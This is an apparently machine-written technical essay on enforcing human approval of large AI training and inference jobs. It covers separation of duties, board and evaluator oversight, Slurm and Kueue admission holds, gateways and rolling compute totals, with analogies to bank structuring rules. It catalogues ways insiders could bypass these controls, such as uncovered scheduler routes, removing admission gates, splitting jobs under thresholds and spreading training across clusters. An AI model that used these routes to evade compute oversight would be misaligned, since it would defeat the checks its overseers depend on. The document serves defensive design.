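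Forethought's version of separation of duties would force an executive to involve several employees. One team would write the document that describes how the model should behave, another would write general code for turning such documents into training data, a third would produce the data, and a fourth would train the model. The lab would calculate a fingerprint of the finished weights, store it in several safe places and regularly check that the weights still matched it. These measures would make a secret order harder to carry out, but they would not stop an executive from openly giving all four teams the same instruction.

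A board-level approver is an obvious answer to that problem, and some labs already involve their boards. OpenAI presents material changes to its governance framework to a committee of its foundation's board, which also oversees safety decisions. thezvi reports that Anthropic's revised safety policy lets the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, among others, veto big capability advances, but that the company can change the policy at any time. Under Google DeepMind's plans, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025), high-risk cases go to corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council.

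How well a board-level approver would work depends on what the chief executive does:

- The chief executive openly orders a frontier run that the head of safety has refused. A director with a veto could stop it, provided that the director hears about the refusal from the head of safety and not only from management.
- The chief executive asks an engineer for a private, four-hour fine-tuning job. No board could review every job this small, so the lab would depend on restricted access to the weights and on an approver who feels able to refuse.
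- The chief executive replaces the head of safety with somebody more agreeable. A veto over individual runs would not prevent this, but a rule that the board must consent to the dismissal might.

Directors also know less than employees about the code and data, and they may not be available when a run needs a decision. A lab should probably ask its board to approve only the few largest runs, and to protect the people who approve the rest. The approval software could send every refusal, and every attempt to override one, directly to an independent director. Even this protection would be weaker at a company whose leaders control the votes that elect the board.

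Outside assessors can supply some of the independence that a board lacks. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Thezvi argues that this falls short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Because the agreements let evaluators investigate and publish, they might discourage an executive from overriding a safety case, but they would not stop the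 run.

Pausing a run should require less agreement than starting one. Under OpenAI's monitoring rule from August, for example, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause an activity after a highest-priority alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A lab could extend this by letting any one approver pause a run and requiring fresh approval from all of them to restart it. An executive who wanted to continue would then need several people to agree, not just one worried employee to stay silent.

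All these answers depend on the lab still having employees who can refuse. Forethought recommends that separate human teams keep control of the different stages of development even after AI systems can do all the work.

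## Enforcing approval at the cluster scheduler

An approver's refusal has no effect unless software keeps the job from starting. The cluster scheduler can hold a job until somebody approves it and end it when it reaches the approved limit.

### One job from submission to start

The request to fine-tune the lab's best model on legal contracts has limits of 256 chips and 6,000 accelerator-hours. Suppose the researcher submits it with a maximum running time of 23 hours.

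1. **Measure.** The scheduler multiplies 256 chips by 23 hours and gets 5,888 accelerator-hours. That is above 1,000, so under the three-tier rule the job needs one approver.
2. **Hold.** The job enters the queue in a state that prevents it from starting and that the researcher cannot change.
3. **Hash.** Software puts the nine fields of the request into one file and calculates its hash.
4. **Sign.** The approver reads that file and signs its hash with a private key, kept on a hardware device. The signature also covers the names of the requester and approver, the limits and the expiry date. Anyone with the matching public key can verify it, but only the private key can produce it.
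5. **Compare.** When 256 chips are free, the scheduler recalculates the hash from the job it is about to start. It checks that this matches the signed hash, that the approval has not expired, and that the signer is an eligible approver other than the researcher. If any of these checks fails, the job stays on hold.
6. **Release.** The scheduler starts the job and marks the approval as used, so that a second job cannot start on it.
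7. **Stop.** After 23 hours, the scheduler ends the job. Until then, it refuses any request for more chips or more time without a new approval.

Each approver should have a separate key. If a central service signed on everybody's behalf, its administrator could approve any job alone.

The request already identifies its weights and data by hash, and it should identify the container the same way. Rehashing a very large dataset every time a job starts would be slow, so the lab could instead keep approved datasets in storage that nobody can alter and compare the hashes in the request with those it recorded when it stored the data.

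### Slurm's submission plugins and held jobs

Slurm is an open-source scheduler used on many supercomputers and AI clusters. Its central program, the controller, accepts jobs and allocates machines to them. A lab can add its own code to the controller as a submission plugin. The controller runs this code whenever a user submits or modifies a job, whichever command they use, according to *Job Submit Plugin API* by SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm. The code can change or reject the request, so it is a good place to check a job against the threshold.

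The plugin receives only the values the user entered, before Slurm fills in any defaults. The lab's code should therefore reject a request that omits the number of chips or the running time. Slurm includes a sample plugin that requires a time limit.

A plugin script should put the job on hold and exit immediately instead of waiting for an approver. The controller runs one copy of the script at a time, and most of its other work stops until the script finishes, which could take an hour if the script waited for approval. Slurm has one kind of hold that the job's owner can release and another that only an administrator can release, and approval requires the administrator's kind.

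The lab then has to write a separate program that runs with administrator rights, verifies the signed approval and releases the job. The program should compare the files again just before the job runs, because they may have changed while it waited. This comparison could go in a prolog, a script written by the lab that Slurm can run when a job starts.

Interactive jobs are harder to compare with an approval. Users' settings often include environment variables, values that a program reads when it starts. Slurm sends these to the controller only for batch jobs, which run from a script submitted in advance. SchedMD suggests the cli_filter plugin for other jobs, but its *cli_filter Plugin API* describes the plugin as running inside the user's command, before that command contacts the controller. A check on the requester's side can help honest users complete a request, but it shouldn't count as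 enforcement. The simplest solution is to accept jobs above the approval threshold only if they are batch jobs.

The lab also has to find out what its cluster does when the script is faulty. According to SchedMD, the controller will not start with an invalid script, but if the script breaks later, the controller falls back to the last version that worked, which may contain an old threshold. Two companies that rent out AI chips describe different behavior in their own installations. TensorWave's *job submission lua plugin* warns that a script that fails to load may do nothing when a user submits a job, while CoreWeave's *lua plugins* warns that an invalid script crashes the controller. The crash is inconvenient but safer, because a script that does nothing could let jobs run without approval.

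### Slurm's account and quality-of-service limits

Slurm can enforce the approved limit without new code. An administrator can set limits on an association, which links a user to an account on a cluster, or on a quality-of-service level, which is a named set of limits and priorities for jobs. For the contracts job, the lab's approval program could create a quality-of-service level that allows 256 chips per job, 23 hours of running time and 360,000 chip-minutes in total (6,000 accelerator-hours).

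SchedMD's *Resource Limits* describes several settings that determine whether these limits work as intended:

- Slurm does not enforce association limits by default. An administrator has to switch enforcement on.
- If several levels define the same limit, Slurm generally applies the first one in a fixed order, even if a later one is stricter. The documentation gives the example of a user limited to 4 jobs who may run 20 because the partition, a group of machines, has its own limit.
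- Recorded use normally fades over time, so a project would slowly regain its budget. A "NoDecay" flag prevents this.
- A limit on one type of chip does not apply to a request that names no type. SchedMD recommends a submission plugin that makes users name one.

When a group of jobs uses up its total budget, Slurm normally kills all of them. A "safe" mode avoids this by starting a job only if the remaining budget covers its full running time, but the job then continues even if an administrator lowers the limit. A lab that withdraws an approval should therefore cancel the job directly or delete the association, which makes Slurm immediately cancel every job that belongs to it.

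### Admission checks in Kubernetes and Kueue

Kubernetes, another open-source system, runs containers across a cluster. Users and programs send requests to its API server, which can check each one against an admission policy. The policy must accept or reject each request immediately, so it cannot hold a job for an approver. Kueue, a queueing system that works on top of Kubernetes, can hold a job until someone approves it.

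Kueue's *Admission* describes two phases. Kueue first reserves quota for the job, which stops other jobs from using the same resources. It then waits for any admission checks the lab has attached to the queue and admits the job once they all pass.

Kueue's *Admission Check* lists four possible states for each check, which are the same in the newer version of Kueue's API. "Pending" holds the job, and "Ready" means the check has passed. "Retry" releases the quota and tries again later, and "Rejected" deactivates the job. If a check changes to "Retry" or "Rejected" after the job has started, Kueue stops the job, so a lab can also use checks to withdraw approval. But users can reactivate a rejected job, so the lab needs to keep its own record of refusals.

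Kueue doesn't include a check for human approval. Kueue's *Develop an AdmissionCheck Controller* lists only two built-in controllers, the programs that set a check's state. One obtains machines from a cloud provider and the other distributes jobs among several clusters. A lab has to write its own controller, which sets the state to "Ready" after verifying the signature and the hash. Only that controller's account should have permission to change the state.

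Kueue reserves chips for a job before the approver reads the request, so the chips stand idle during the wait. Kueue has a second kind of hold, an admission gate, that applies before it reserves quota. According to Kueue's *Labels and Annotations*, a user or program can add a gate only when creating the job and can only remove it afterwards. This rule doesn't restrict who may remove the gate, so without a further policy, a requester who can edit the job could remove it. A lab should use both the gate, to keep chips in use during the wait, and the admission check, to prevent the job from starting if somebody removes the gate early.

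Kueue can also stop a job after a set running time, which would be 82,800 seconds for the contracts job. The requester supplies this number with the job, so an admission policy has to require it and the controller has to compare it with the approved limit.

### Jobs that Kueue does not manage

Kueue's checks apply only to jobs that go through Kueue. Kueue's *Setup a Job Admission Policy* provides a sample policy that rejects jobs without a queue name, but only in namespaces (sections of a cluster, often one for each team) that an administrator has labelled. In an unlabelled namespace, Kubernetes would not reject such a job and Kueue would not manage it. A lab that often adds teams will eventually forget to label a namespace.

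A safer arrangement covers everything except a short list of exemptions. Kueue's *Setup manageJobsWithoutQueueName* describes a setting that, when switched on, makes Kueue suspend any job without a queue name. By default, the setting exempts only two namespaces, those of Kubernetes and Kueue themselves. The lab then has to control who can start anything in those two.

A job can also use more chips than Kueue has counted. Kueue treats a job with no specified resource needs as using none, so its documentation includes a policy that rejects such jobs. An admitted job may create smaller jobs that don't need separate admission, so the approved specification has to cover them too. Jobs can also grow after they start. The notes for an August 2026 release, *github kubernetes-sigs/kueue v0.19.1*, describe a change that keeps the group size of one type of job constant while Kueue manages it. Disabling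 the change would restore what the notes call a "quota bypass".

Admission policies also need protection, because an administrator with enough permissions can delete them. Kubernetes does not apply ordinary policies to changes in the policies themselves, since a faulty one could then block its own repair. Version 1.36 introduced policies that the API server loads from its own disk before it accepts requests (Kubernetes, 2026). These can forbid the deletion of ordinary policies, and nobody can remove them through the API server. They reached beta in version 1.37 (Kubernetes, 2026). Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* adds that each API server reads its own files, so a lab with several servers must keep them matching. Anyone who can write to those disks can still change the policies.

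The table shows how much of the job's path each system provides.

| Step | Slurm | Kubernetes with Kueue | What the lab must write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | A place to run code on every submission | Admission policies | The threshold rules |
| Hold | Administrator's hold | Admission gate and admission check | Code that holds every job above the threshold |
| Hash and sign | None | None | The request form, choice of approver and signing |
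| Compare | A place to run code when a job starts | A check without a controller for human approval | The comparison |
| Release | Administrator's command | The "Ready" state | The program that verifies an approval and releases the job |
| Stop | Time, account and quality-of-service limits | Maximum running time and quota | Code that copies the approved limits into these settings |

Most of the new code concerns the approval itself, because both systems can already hold, release and stop jobs.

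### Four conditions for stopping one person

These mechanisms prevent one person from starting a large job alone only if four conditions hold at the same time.

1. **Every route to the chips passes through the check.** This includes other clusters and rented cloud machines. On a cluster that runs Slurm on top of Kubernetes, as CoreWeave's does, it also includes jobs that go straight to Kubernetes without passing through Slurm.
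2. **The requester controls neither the scheduler nor an approver's signing key.** An administrator who submits a job is also a requester, so changes to the list of approvers or the controller's code need their own approval.
3. **The approved specification matches what runs.** The hash must cover the code, data, starting weights and launch settings, and the scheduler must compare it at the start of the job as well as at submission.
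4. **The system refuses jobs when the check is unavailable.** Kueue does this for a whole queue if an admission check is missing or its controller is not active. In Kubernetes, an admission policy can have a failure setting of "Fail", which rejects a request that the API server cannot evaluate.

The fourth condition gives the lab a reason to keep small and large jobs in separate queues. If the approval program breaks, the large queue stops while small experiments continue in the other. The small queue must then have firm limits that do not depend on the approval program.

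A lab will also need a way to start an urgent job if the approval check is down for a long time. Google uses its deployment check's emergency override as a backup in case the check breaks. For a job that reads the best model's weights, the override should also require a second person's approval.

### Average coverage and the one uncovered route

Suppose staff start 5,000 jobs a day and 4,990 pass through the check, a coverage of 99.8 percent. If mistakes are equally likely in every job, the check will examine 998 of every 1,000 mistaken jobs. The lab could reasonably accept that as protection against accidents.

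The same figure means little for an insider, who can choose how to start a job. If one of the ten uncovered jobs used a route that could also start a large run, an insider who finds that route will avoid the check every time. Doubling the number of covered jobs would raise the average without making the insider any more likely to face the check. Someone with stolen credentials is in between, because they can use only the routes open to that account but may have time to look for them.

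Partial coverage still gives some protection against insiders. Searching for an unusual route takes effort, which may deter an opportunist, and may leave traces in the logs. But the lab can't measure this benefit by counting jobs, so it should list the routes and treat any uncovered one as an open fault, however few people use it.

Ordinary operations create such routes without anyone intending harm. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026), an account of how the video-generation company Runway uses Kueue, mentions debugging containers and system components that use chips without Kueue accounting for them. Runway noticed these because they caused confusing delays, in which Kueue admitted a job but no machine was free to run it.

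Kubernetes' security documentation lists four places where somebody with direct access can bypass the API server's controls: the files from which a machine starts containers by itself, the interface of the kubelet (the program that manages containers on each machine), the cluster's database, and the connection to the software that runs the containers. The remedy for all four is to restrict who and what can reach them. Researchers should have no direct access to the machines or the database, and the few administrators who have it should not be able to use it alone.

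Monitoring tools need particular care because they often have broad permission to contact the kubelet. Kubernetes warns that one such permission, even in a form that looks read-only, lets its holder run commands in any container on the machine. Kubernetes' *Kubelet authentication/authorization* describes narrower permissions, on by default in version 1.36, that let a tool read a machine's health or list its containers without letting it run commands in them.

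A lab should test each route on its list by submitting a harmless job without approval and confirming that it fails. Somebody who did not build the check should also look for routes missing from the list. As a second barrier, the lab can release the keys to its best model's weights only to jobs with a valid approval, on the same principle as Google's Binary Authorization for Borg. A job that avoided the scheduler could then use the chips but not read the weights. This second barrier would not stop somebody from training a new model from scratch.

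### Allocation and use

A scheduler controls which machines a job gets and for how long, but it has much less control over what people do with those machines once they are allocated. Three common kinds of work show this.

In an interactive session, a researcher might reserve 512 chips for eight hours to find the cause of a crash, typing commands as the investigation proceeds. The scheduler can calculate the session's size, 4,096 accelerator-hours, but no hash can cover commands the researcher hasn't written yet. The approver is therefore agreeing to let a person use the chips rather than approving a particular job.

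A lab can also keep interactive sessions small and limit what they can reach. For example, it could allow up to 16 accelerators for 12 hours (192 accelerator-hours), without access to the best model's weights or the internet. Researchers usually need a large session only when a fault appears at large scale. A second engineer could watch those sessions live, while software records the commands where neither engineer can edit them. Permission to run commands inside a running container needs the same limits, since using it turns an approved batch job into an interactive session.

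**Long-running jobs that load new code.** Some research teams start one large job that waits for tasks and distributes them among its machines. The cluster scheduler makes one decision about the whole job, even if it uses 512 chips for two weeks (172,032 accelerator-hours). Any colleague who can send the job a task can then use its chips without submitting anything to the cluster.

If a job has a fixed purpose, the lab can prevent it from loading new code by making the container's contents read-only, blocking downloads over the network, and allowing new settings only from a location where a second person reviews changes. These restrictions would not suit a shared research job, which exists to run new code. The lab would have to apply its approval rule again inside such a job, requiring a signed approval for every task above a threshold. Smaller tasks could run within the project's limits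 on data and credentials.

**Inference servers already running.** Requests to a model that is already serving users don't require a scheduling decision, because the chips were allocated long before. The earlier example had 6,400 agents running on 1,024 chips. At that ratio, a public service with 100,000 similar chips could run 625,000 agents. One employee could direct 6,400 agents with about 1 percent of that capacity, and the total traffic might look normal.

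### Limits at the inference gateway

Once a server is running, the control must apply to each request instead of to the job. An inference gateway is a program that every request must pass through before it reaches a model. It identifies the caller, looks up what that caller may use, and forwards or refuses the request.

Suppose an employee has no special approval and so may run up to 300 agents and generate a billion tokens a day. The gateway would apply those limits as follows:

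1. It traces the API key to a person or project. A key that belongs only to "research" is not enough, because the gateway could not tell one person's use from a whole department's.
2. It counts the agents that the person already has running. The 301st agent needs an approval.
3. It deducts the longest possible answer from the person's daily tokens before forwarding the request, because nobody knows in advance how long the answer will be. It returns the unused part afterwards.
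4. It sends the request and answer through the safety classifiers. If the caller asks for a model without them, the gateway requires a signed approval that names the test and the model.

An agent that produces 40 tokens a second generates about 3.5 million tokens a day, so 300 of them would generate about a billion. The two limits are about equivalent for agents that work continuously. The limit on agents matters more when somebody runs thousands of them for an hour, and the limit on tokens matters more when somebody uses a much faster model.

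The gateway must meet the same four conditions as the scheduler. The servers must refuse any connection that does not come from the gateway, and nobody should be able to change their own limit. Staff who maintain the servers will sometimes have to test one directly, so they need a separate test server or a short approval.

Refusing requests when the approval check is unavailable would do more harm at a gateway than at a scheduler, because it would cut off customers. A lab could use separate gateways for the public and for staff. If the approval program fails, the public gateway could keep running on the last approved settings for a few hours, while the internal one refuses new large uses. The lab would then also need to strictly limit employees' use of the public gateway, or they could use it to avoid approval.

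A gateway still can't verify that an agent's work is what the approver intended. It can record the requests for later review, and it can immediately stop a person's agents if they turn out to be doing something else.

### Idle chips and delay

The cost of waiting for approval depends on whether the scheduler reserves chips before the approver responds. Suppose a 1,024-chip job arrives at six in the evening and its approver reads the request at eight the next morning. If Kueue has already reserved the quota, the chips sit idle for 14 hours, wasting 14,336 chip-hours, or about $43,000 at $3 per chip-hour. If an admission gate holds the job before the reservation, other jobs can use the chips overnight.

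Runway lends idle chips in a similar way, though its chips are reserved for teams rather than held for jobs awaiting approval. Kafonek and Dorsey describe a shared queue that borrows unused capacity and returns it when the owner needs it. They report that chip utilization rose by more than 20 percentage points. The job with the reservation may wait 20 to 30 minutes for the interrupted jobs to shut down. If all 1,024 chips were unproductive for 30 minutes, the lab would lose 512 accelerator-hours, worth about $1,500.

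Holding the job early keeps chips from sitting idle during review, but the researcher still has to wait for approval. A researcher can reduce the delay by requesting approval as soon as the specification is final, even if chips will not be available for another day. The approver can then review the request while the job would have been in the queue anyway. A series of small experiments still needs approved limits for the whole project.

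### Restarting an approved run

Large training runs crash often because a fault in one machine can stop all the others. Suppose a run on 10,000 chips crashes five times a day. If each restart had to wait an hour for somebody's approval, the run would lose 50,000 of its 240,000 chip-hours every day, or 21 percent.

An automatic restart should therefore need no new approval if it meets all of these conditions:

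- The hash of the specification is unchanged.
- The job starts from weights that the same run saved, and the cluster's own software recorded their hash when it saved them.
- It uses no more chips than the approver allowed.
- It fits within the remaining accelerator-hours and the approval has not expired.
- The number of restarts that day is below a set limit, such as 20.

An automatic restart doesn't need a new human approval, but the scheduler still compares the job with the original one. SchedMD describes Slurm's submission plugin as running when a user submits or modifies a job, so a lab shouldn't rely on it to check automatic restarts. The script that runs at the start of each job is a better place for that check. In Kueue, the lab's controller can verify the original approval again and set the admission check to "Ready" within seconds. The program that restarts jobs should have permission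 to restart only those with a valid approval. Otherwise, anyone who controlled it could start a new job as a "restart".

The remaining budget needs a margin for work lost in crashes. If the contracts job crashes after ten hours, it has used 2,560 accelerator-hours and has 3,440 left, enough for 13 hours and 26 minutes on 256 chips. If it needed the full 23 hours, it could repeat only 26 minutes of work. A job that saves its weights once an hour could lose more than that in a single crash, and the scheduler would then stop it shortly before it finished. The requester should ask for a margin based on how often the job saves and how often similar jobs fail. The time limit has to count running time across all attempts.

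After some crashes, engineers may have to skip a damaged part of the data or lower the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the weights. Approvers can accept a range of changes in advance, such as lowering the learning rate by up to half or skipping up to 0.1 percent of the data. The signed specification would contain these ranges, and the scheduler would check the new settings against them. A new dataset, a new reward program or a change to the safeguards should still go back to the approvers. For its few largest runs, a lab should keep approvers on call day and night. At $3 an hour per chip, 10,000 idle chips cost $30,000 an hour, far more than paying two people to be available.

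## Counting split jobs as one

A training run that crashes and restarts five times may appear in the scheduler's records as several jobs, but the scheduler can count them together because they share one approval. Jobs below the approval threshold have no approval to connect them. If the scheduler checks each of these jobs against the threshold separately, a project can use any amount of computing without approval as long as each job is small enough.

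In the earlier example of a cluster with 5,000 jobs a day, a threshold of 1,000 accelerator-hours left 4,900 jobs unreviewed. Together those jobs used 175,000 accelerator-hours a day, about seven times what 1,024 chips can supply. Most of that work would be honest, but testing each job alone could not reveal whether one person was responsible for a large part of it.

### Why honest research arrives in small pieces

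A parameter sweep runs the same training code many times with different settings to find the best ones. Trying eight learning rates with five mixtures of data, and running each combination five times to allow for chance, takes 200 jobs. At 60 accelerator-hours each, the jobs use 12,000 accelerator-hours in total.

Long runs also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights partway through training, and researchers test these to see whether the model is still improving. A three-week run that saves a checkpoint every six hours produces 84. If the lab tests each on 25 sets of questions, it runs 2,100 evaluation jobs. At two accelerator-hours per job, that is 4,200 accelerator-hours.

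The sweep and the evaluations total 2,300 jobs and 16,200 accelerator-hours, and no job uses more than 60 accelerator-hours. If a lab treated splitting work into many jobs as suspicious in itself, it would have to suspect nearly every research team.

### Cash deposits and the $10,000 report

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. They have the same difficulty detecting split transactions, because many honest customers deposit cash in small amounts. The law requires banks to count some related transactions as one, and makes splitting transactions to avoid a report a separate crime.

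The rule for adding transactions together is a federal regulation, *Aggregation* (eCFR). A bank must treat cash transactions at any of its US branches as one if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in cash in or cash out during one business day. A shopkeeper who deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $6,000 at another in the afternoon triggers a report, whatever the reason for making two deposits.

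The crime, called structuring, depends on purpose. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it an offence to arrange transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reports. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another US law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

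Structuring has no fixed period. FinCEN (the Treasury's financial crimes unit) and the bank regulators explain in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that it can involve any amount, and several days, banks or people acting together. Deposits of $6,000 on Tuesday and $6,000 on Wednesday don't trigger the daily report, but they are a crime if the customer split the money to avoid the report.

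### Split purchases in government procurement

US government buyers may use quicker procedures for small purchases, so they have a reason to split large ones. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)'s *Simplified Acquisition Procedures* (2026) forbids them to split a larger purchase "merely to" qualify for those procedures. A rewritten version of the rule, FAR Overhaul's *Simplified Procedures for Noncommercial Acquisitions*, keeps the word "merely".

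*Split Purchases*, the US Army's guidance for staff who carry government purchase cards, defines a split purchase as intentionally breaking down a known requirement, where the requirement is the total known at the time of purchase. This covers splitting a requirement among several sellers or among several buyers under the same supervisor. It also covers a monthly service whose payments are small but whose known yearly total is above the limit. It does not cover a buyer who places a $6,000 order on Monday and then, on Wednesday, receives and fills an unexpected $5,000 request from the same customer.

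| Rule | What it adds up | Period | Does intent matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank aggregation | One person's cash in, or cash out, at all of a bank's US branches | One business day | No, but the bank must know that the transactions belong together |
| Structuring offence | Any cash transactions arranged to avoid a report | One or more days | Yes |
| Army split purchases | The requirement known at the first purchase | A day, a longer period or a year | Yes |

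To decide which jobs to hold, a lab should copy the bank aggregation rule. A scheduler cannot judge intent, and a project that runs 40,000 accelerator-hours in small jobs uses the same amount of compute whether or not the splitting was deliberate. The Army's test would also miss most research, because a researcher who chooses each experiment after seeing the last one never knows the total in advance. A lab can still forbid deliberate splitting in its staff policy, which lets a manager hear the employee's explanation before deciding whether anyone broke the rule.

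A ban on splitting jobs is unlikely to be enough by itself. Jackson Kelly's *GSA Releases Audit Report of its Purchase Card Program* reports that auditors at the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, found that split transactions remained a problem even though they were prohibited. In a random sample of 35 transactions, 23 lacked required documents, and the agency could later produce them for only six of those. A scheduler, by contrast, records every job without relying on anyone to file paperwork.

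### Ten jobs of 4,000 accelerator-hours

Suppose a lab requires a second approver at 20,000 accelerator-hours. A project submits ten jobs of 4,000 each, two a day from Monday to Friday. If the lab checks each job separately, none needs a second approver, although together they use 40,000 accelerator-hours, twice the threshold.

A rolling total adds up use over a moving period. With a seven-day total for the project, the scheduler stops at the fifth job:

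| Job | Day | Project total, including this job | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday | 4,000 | Starts |
| 2 | Monday | 8,000 | Starts |
| 3 | Tuesday | 12,000 | Starts |
| 4 | Tuesday | 16,000 | Starts |
| 5 | Wednesday | 20,000 | Waits for approval |

The approver is deciding whether the project should have 40,000 accelerator-hours, so they should see the four earlier jobs as well as the fifth and ask what else the project plans to run.

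The scheduler has to count jobs before they finish. If the project submitted all ten within a minute and the scheduler counted only hours already used, the total would be zero each time. A better calculation is:

total = hours used in the last seven days + maximum hours left for queued and running jobs + maximum hours of the new job

When a job ends early, the scheduler subtracts the hours the job did not use. Hours used under an approval should count only against that approval's limit. Otherwise, one approved run would hold up all the project's small experiments for a week.

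The total should also cover a rolling seven-day window. If the total restarted every Monday, a project could use almost 40,000 accelerator-hours across a Sunday and a Monday without reaching the threshold in either week.

### Why a seven-day total needs a longer one beside it

A project that uses 19,999 accelerator-hours every week never reaches a seven-day threshold of 20,000, but it uses about 1.04 million over 52 weeks. Running 119 chips all year would provide that many hours, as would running 1,024 chips for about six weeks. On H100s at 40 percent utilization, the total is about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 15 times the level that the European Commission treats as a sign of a general-purpose model.

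This could easily happen by accident, since a team with 119 chips of its own might just keep them busy. But a second person should know about a project of that size, and a lab can ensure this by applying several periods at once. The limits for longer periods should rise more slowly than the periods themselves, as in this illustration:

| Period | Limit in accelerator-hours | When steady use of 19,999 a week reaches it |
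|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 20,000 | Never |
| 30 days | 40,000 | Third week |
| 365 days | 150,000 | Eighth week, if nobody acted in the third |

With all three limits in force, a project can use less than 150,000 accelerator-hours a year without approval, about a seventh of what the seven-day limit alone would allow. However, more ordinary teams will have to ask for approval. A team that uses 5,000 accelerator-hours every week would stay below the other two limits but reach the yearly one in its thirtieth week. That seems a reasonable time for somebody outside the team to look at its work.

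### Totals by person, project and budget

The scheduler also needs a rule for whose jobs to add together. A lab can keep several totals at once, each grouping the same jobs differently.

| Total | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Person | One employee, or a thief using that employee's account, whose jobs are spread over several projects | Work that several people share |
| Project | Several people working on the same thing | Work that continues in another project |
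| Budget | Related projects that the same manager pays for | Work charged to several budgets, or a small project inside a very large budget |
| Model lineage | A model trained in stages by different people over many months | Inference, evaluations and separate models that share no weights |

The bank aggregation rule covers transactions "by or on behalf of" a person. Similarly, a lab should count jobs started by a service account or an AI agent towards the person who set it to work. The scheduler can do this only if every account belongs to a named person and every job to a real project. Creating an account or project therefore needs a separate check, since a new one would start with no usage counted against it.

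Totaling jobs by budget resembles how the Army treats several buyers under one supervisor. This total is the least precise of the four because managers' budgets vary so much in size. A lab should probably use it only to tell a manager that several projects have grown together, and use the other three totals to decide which jobs to hold.

### Cumulative compute along a model's lineage

A lineage total adds up the compute used to produce one set of weights, regardless of who ran the jobs or when. Suppose an employee trains a model further for 4,000 accelerator-hours in January. In March, a colleague on another project trains the resulting model for another 4,000, and three others do the same in turn in May, July and September. If they use little other compute, none of them comes near a personal or project limit. But the fifth job brings the lineage total to 20,000 accelerator-hours, and an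 approver can then ask how the combined training has changed the model.

The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports relating to currency in excess of $10,000* (2013) also links cash payments by more than the day they arrive. It requires a business to report more than $10,000 in cash received in one transaction or in two or more related ones. For models, a lab can define "related" exactly, by treating two jobs as related if one starts from weights that the other produced.

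The scheduler should count only the compute added since the last approved version of a model. If the total also included the 10 million accelerator-hours that a lab's best model might take to train, everything made from that model would already be far above the approval threshold, and the scheduler would hold even a ten-minute experiment. Approvers can still see the full history.

Some jobs combine several models into one, so the scheduler must also avoid counting a shared ancestor's compute twice. If two models each added 1,000 accelerator-hours to the same 10-million-hour original and somebody merges them, the full total is 10,002,000, not 20,002,000.

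A lineage total is little help in catching the 200-job sweep, because each job produces a separate model and adds only 60 accelerator-hours to that model's lineage. The project total catches the sweep. If a model is trained on another model's answers, the lineage record should also list the job that generated them, and the lineage total should include that job's accelerator-hours.

None of these totals would catch the four-hour fine-tuning job, which still needs the triggers based on inputs and destinations.

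### Training spread over several clusters

Very large training runs have usually needed many chips in one place, because in standard training the machines exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast links. A lab might therefore expect to notice such a run without adding up separate jobs, but newer methods need far less communication between machines.

In one of these, DiLoCo, each group of machines trains its own copy of the model separately for many steps, and then the groups average their changes. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) summarises earlier work in which the method trained models of up to 10 billion parameters with up to 500 times less communication. With up to eight copies, it matched the quality of standard training.

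*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured how much quality a small language model lost when its training was split between two groups of machines. Perplexity, where lower is better, was 34.1 with standard training, 35.4 when DiLoCo combined the groups' copies of the model every 128 steps, and 36.4 when it combined them every 512 steps. The paper's new method reached 35.5 and exchanged 6.7 gigabytes of data, compared with 94 gigabytes for DiLoCo at 128 steps. With four groups, DiLoCo at 128 steps did slightly better than standard training, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

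*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes the requirement that all groups hold exactly the same weights after each exchange. In its experiments, this left chips idle less often and made training more robust to failed communication, while the models learned about as well as with DiLoCo. The method is meant for collaborators in different places and organisations. Results for models of up to 10 billion parameters don't show how well such methods would work for a lab's largest runs, but a lab should not assume that a large run must stay in one cluster.

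These methods reduce communication between machines much more than they reduce computation. A run spread over four clusters still uses a similar number of accelerator-hours, so a rolling total remains useful if it combines usage from every cluster, including rented ones. Four separate totals would each show only a quarter of the run. A limit on chips in use at once must also apply to all clusters combined. The job that combines the copies must list all of them so that the lineage total includes the compute used to produce each one.

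Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss the same problem between countries in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. One remedy they describe is "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets others verify it, and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. They consider this difficult between states that don't trust each other. It is much easier for a lab, which can read its own schedulers' records and compare them with metered use, but the lab should likewise count every cluster, however small.

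### Alerts that reviewers can keep up with

When a total reaches its limit, the scheduler holds the next job and somebody reviews it. A lab may also want alerts about patterns below the limit, such as a project that stops just short of the limit every week. Those alerts can quickly overwhelm the people who investigate them.

Banks have this problem with deposits just under $10,000. FinCEN says that transactions at or near that amount do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid currency reporting. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* says that a senior Treasury official called it inefficient and unnecessary to spend time and money reporting such data about legitimate businesses.

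A lab can estimate how much work reviewing alerts would take. Suppose 2,000 people use the cluster and 5 percent of them come within 10 percent of their weekly limit each week. Alerting on each of them would produce 100 alerts a week, or 5,200 a year, of which perhaps one would concern a malicious employee. At 30 minutes per alert, review would take 50 hours a week.

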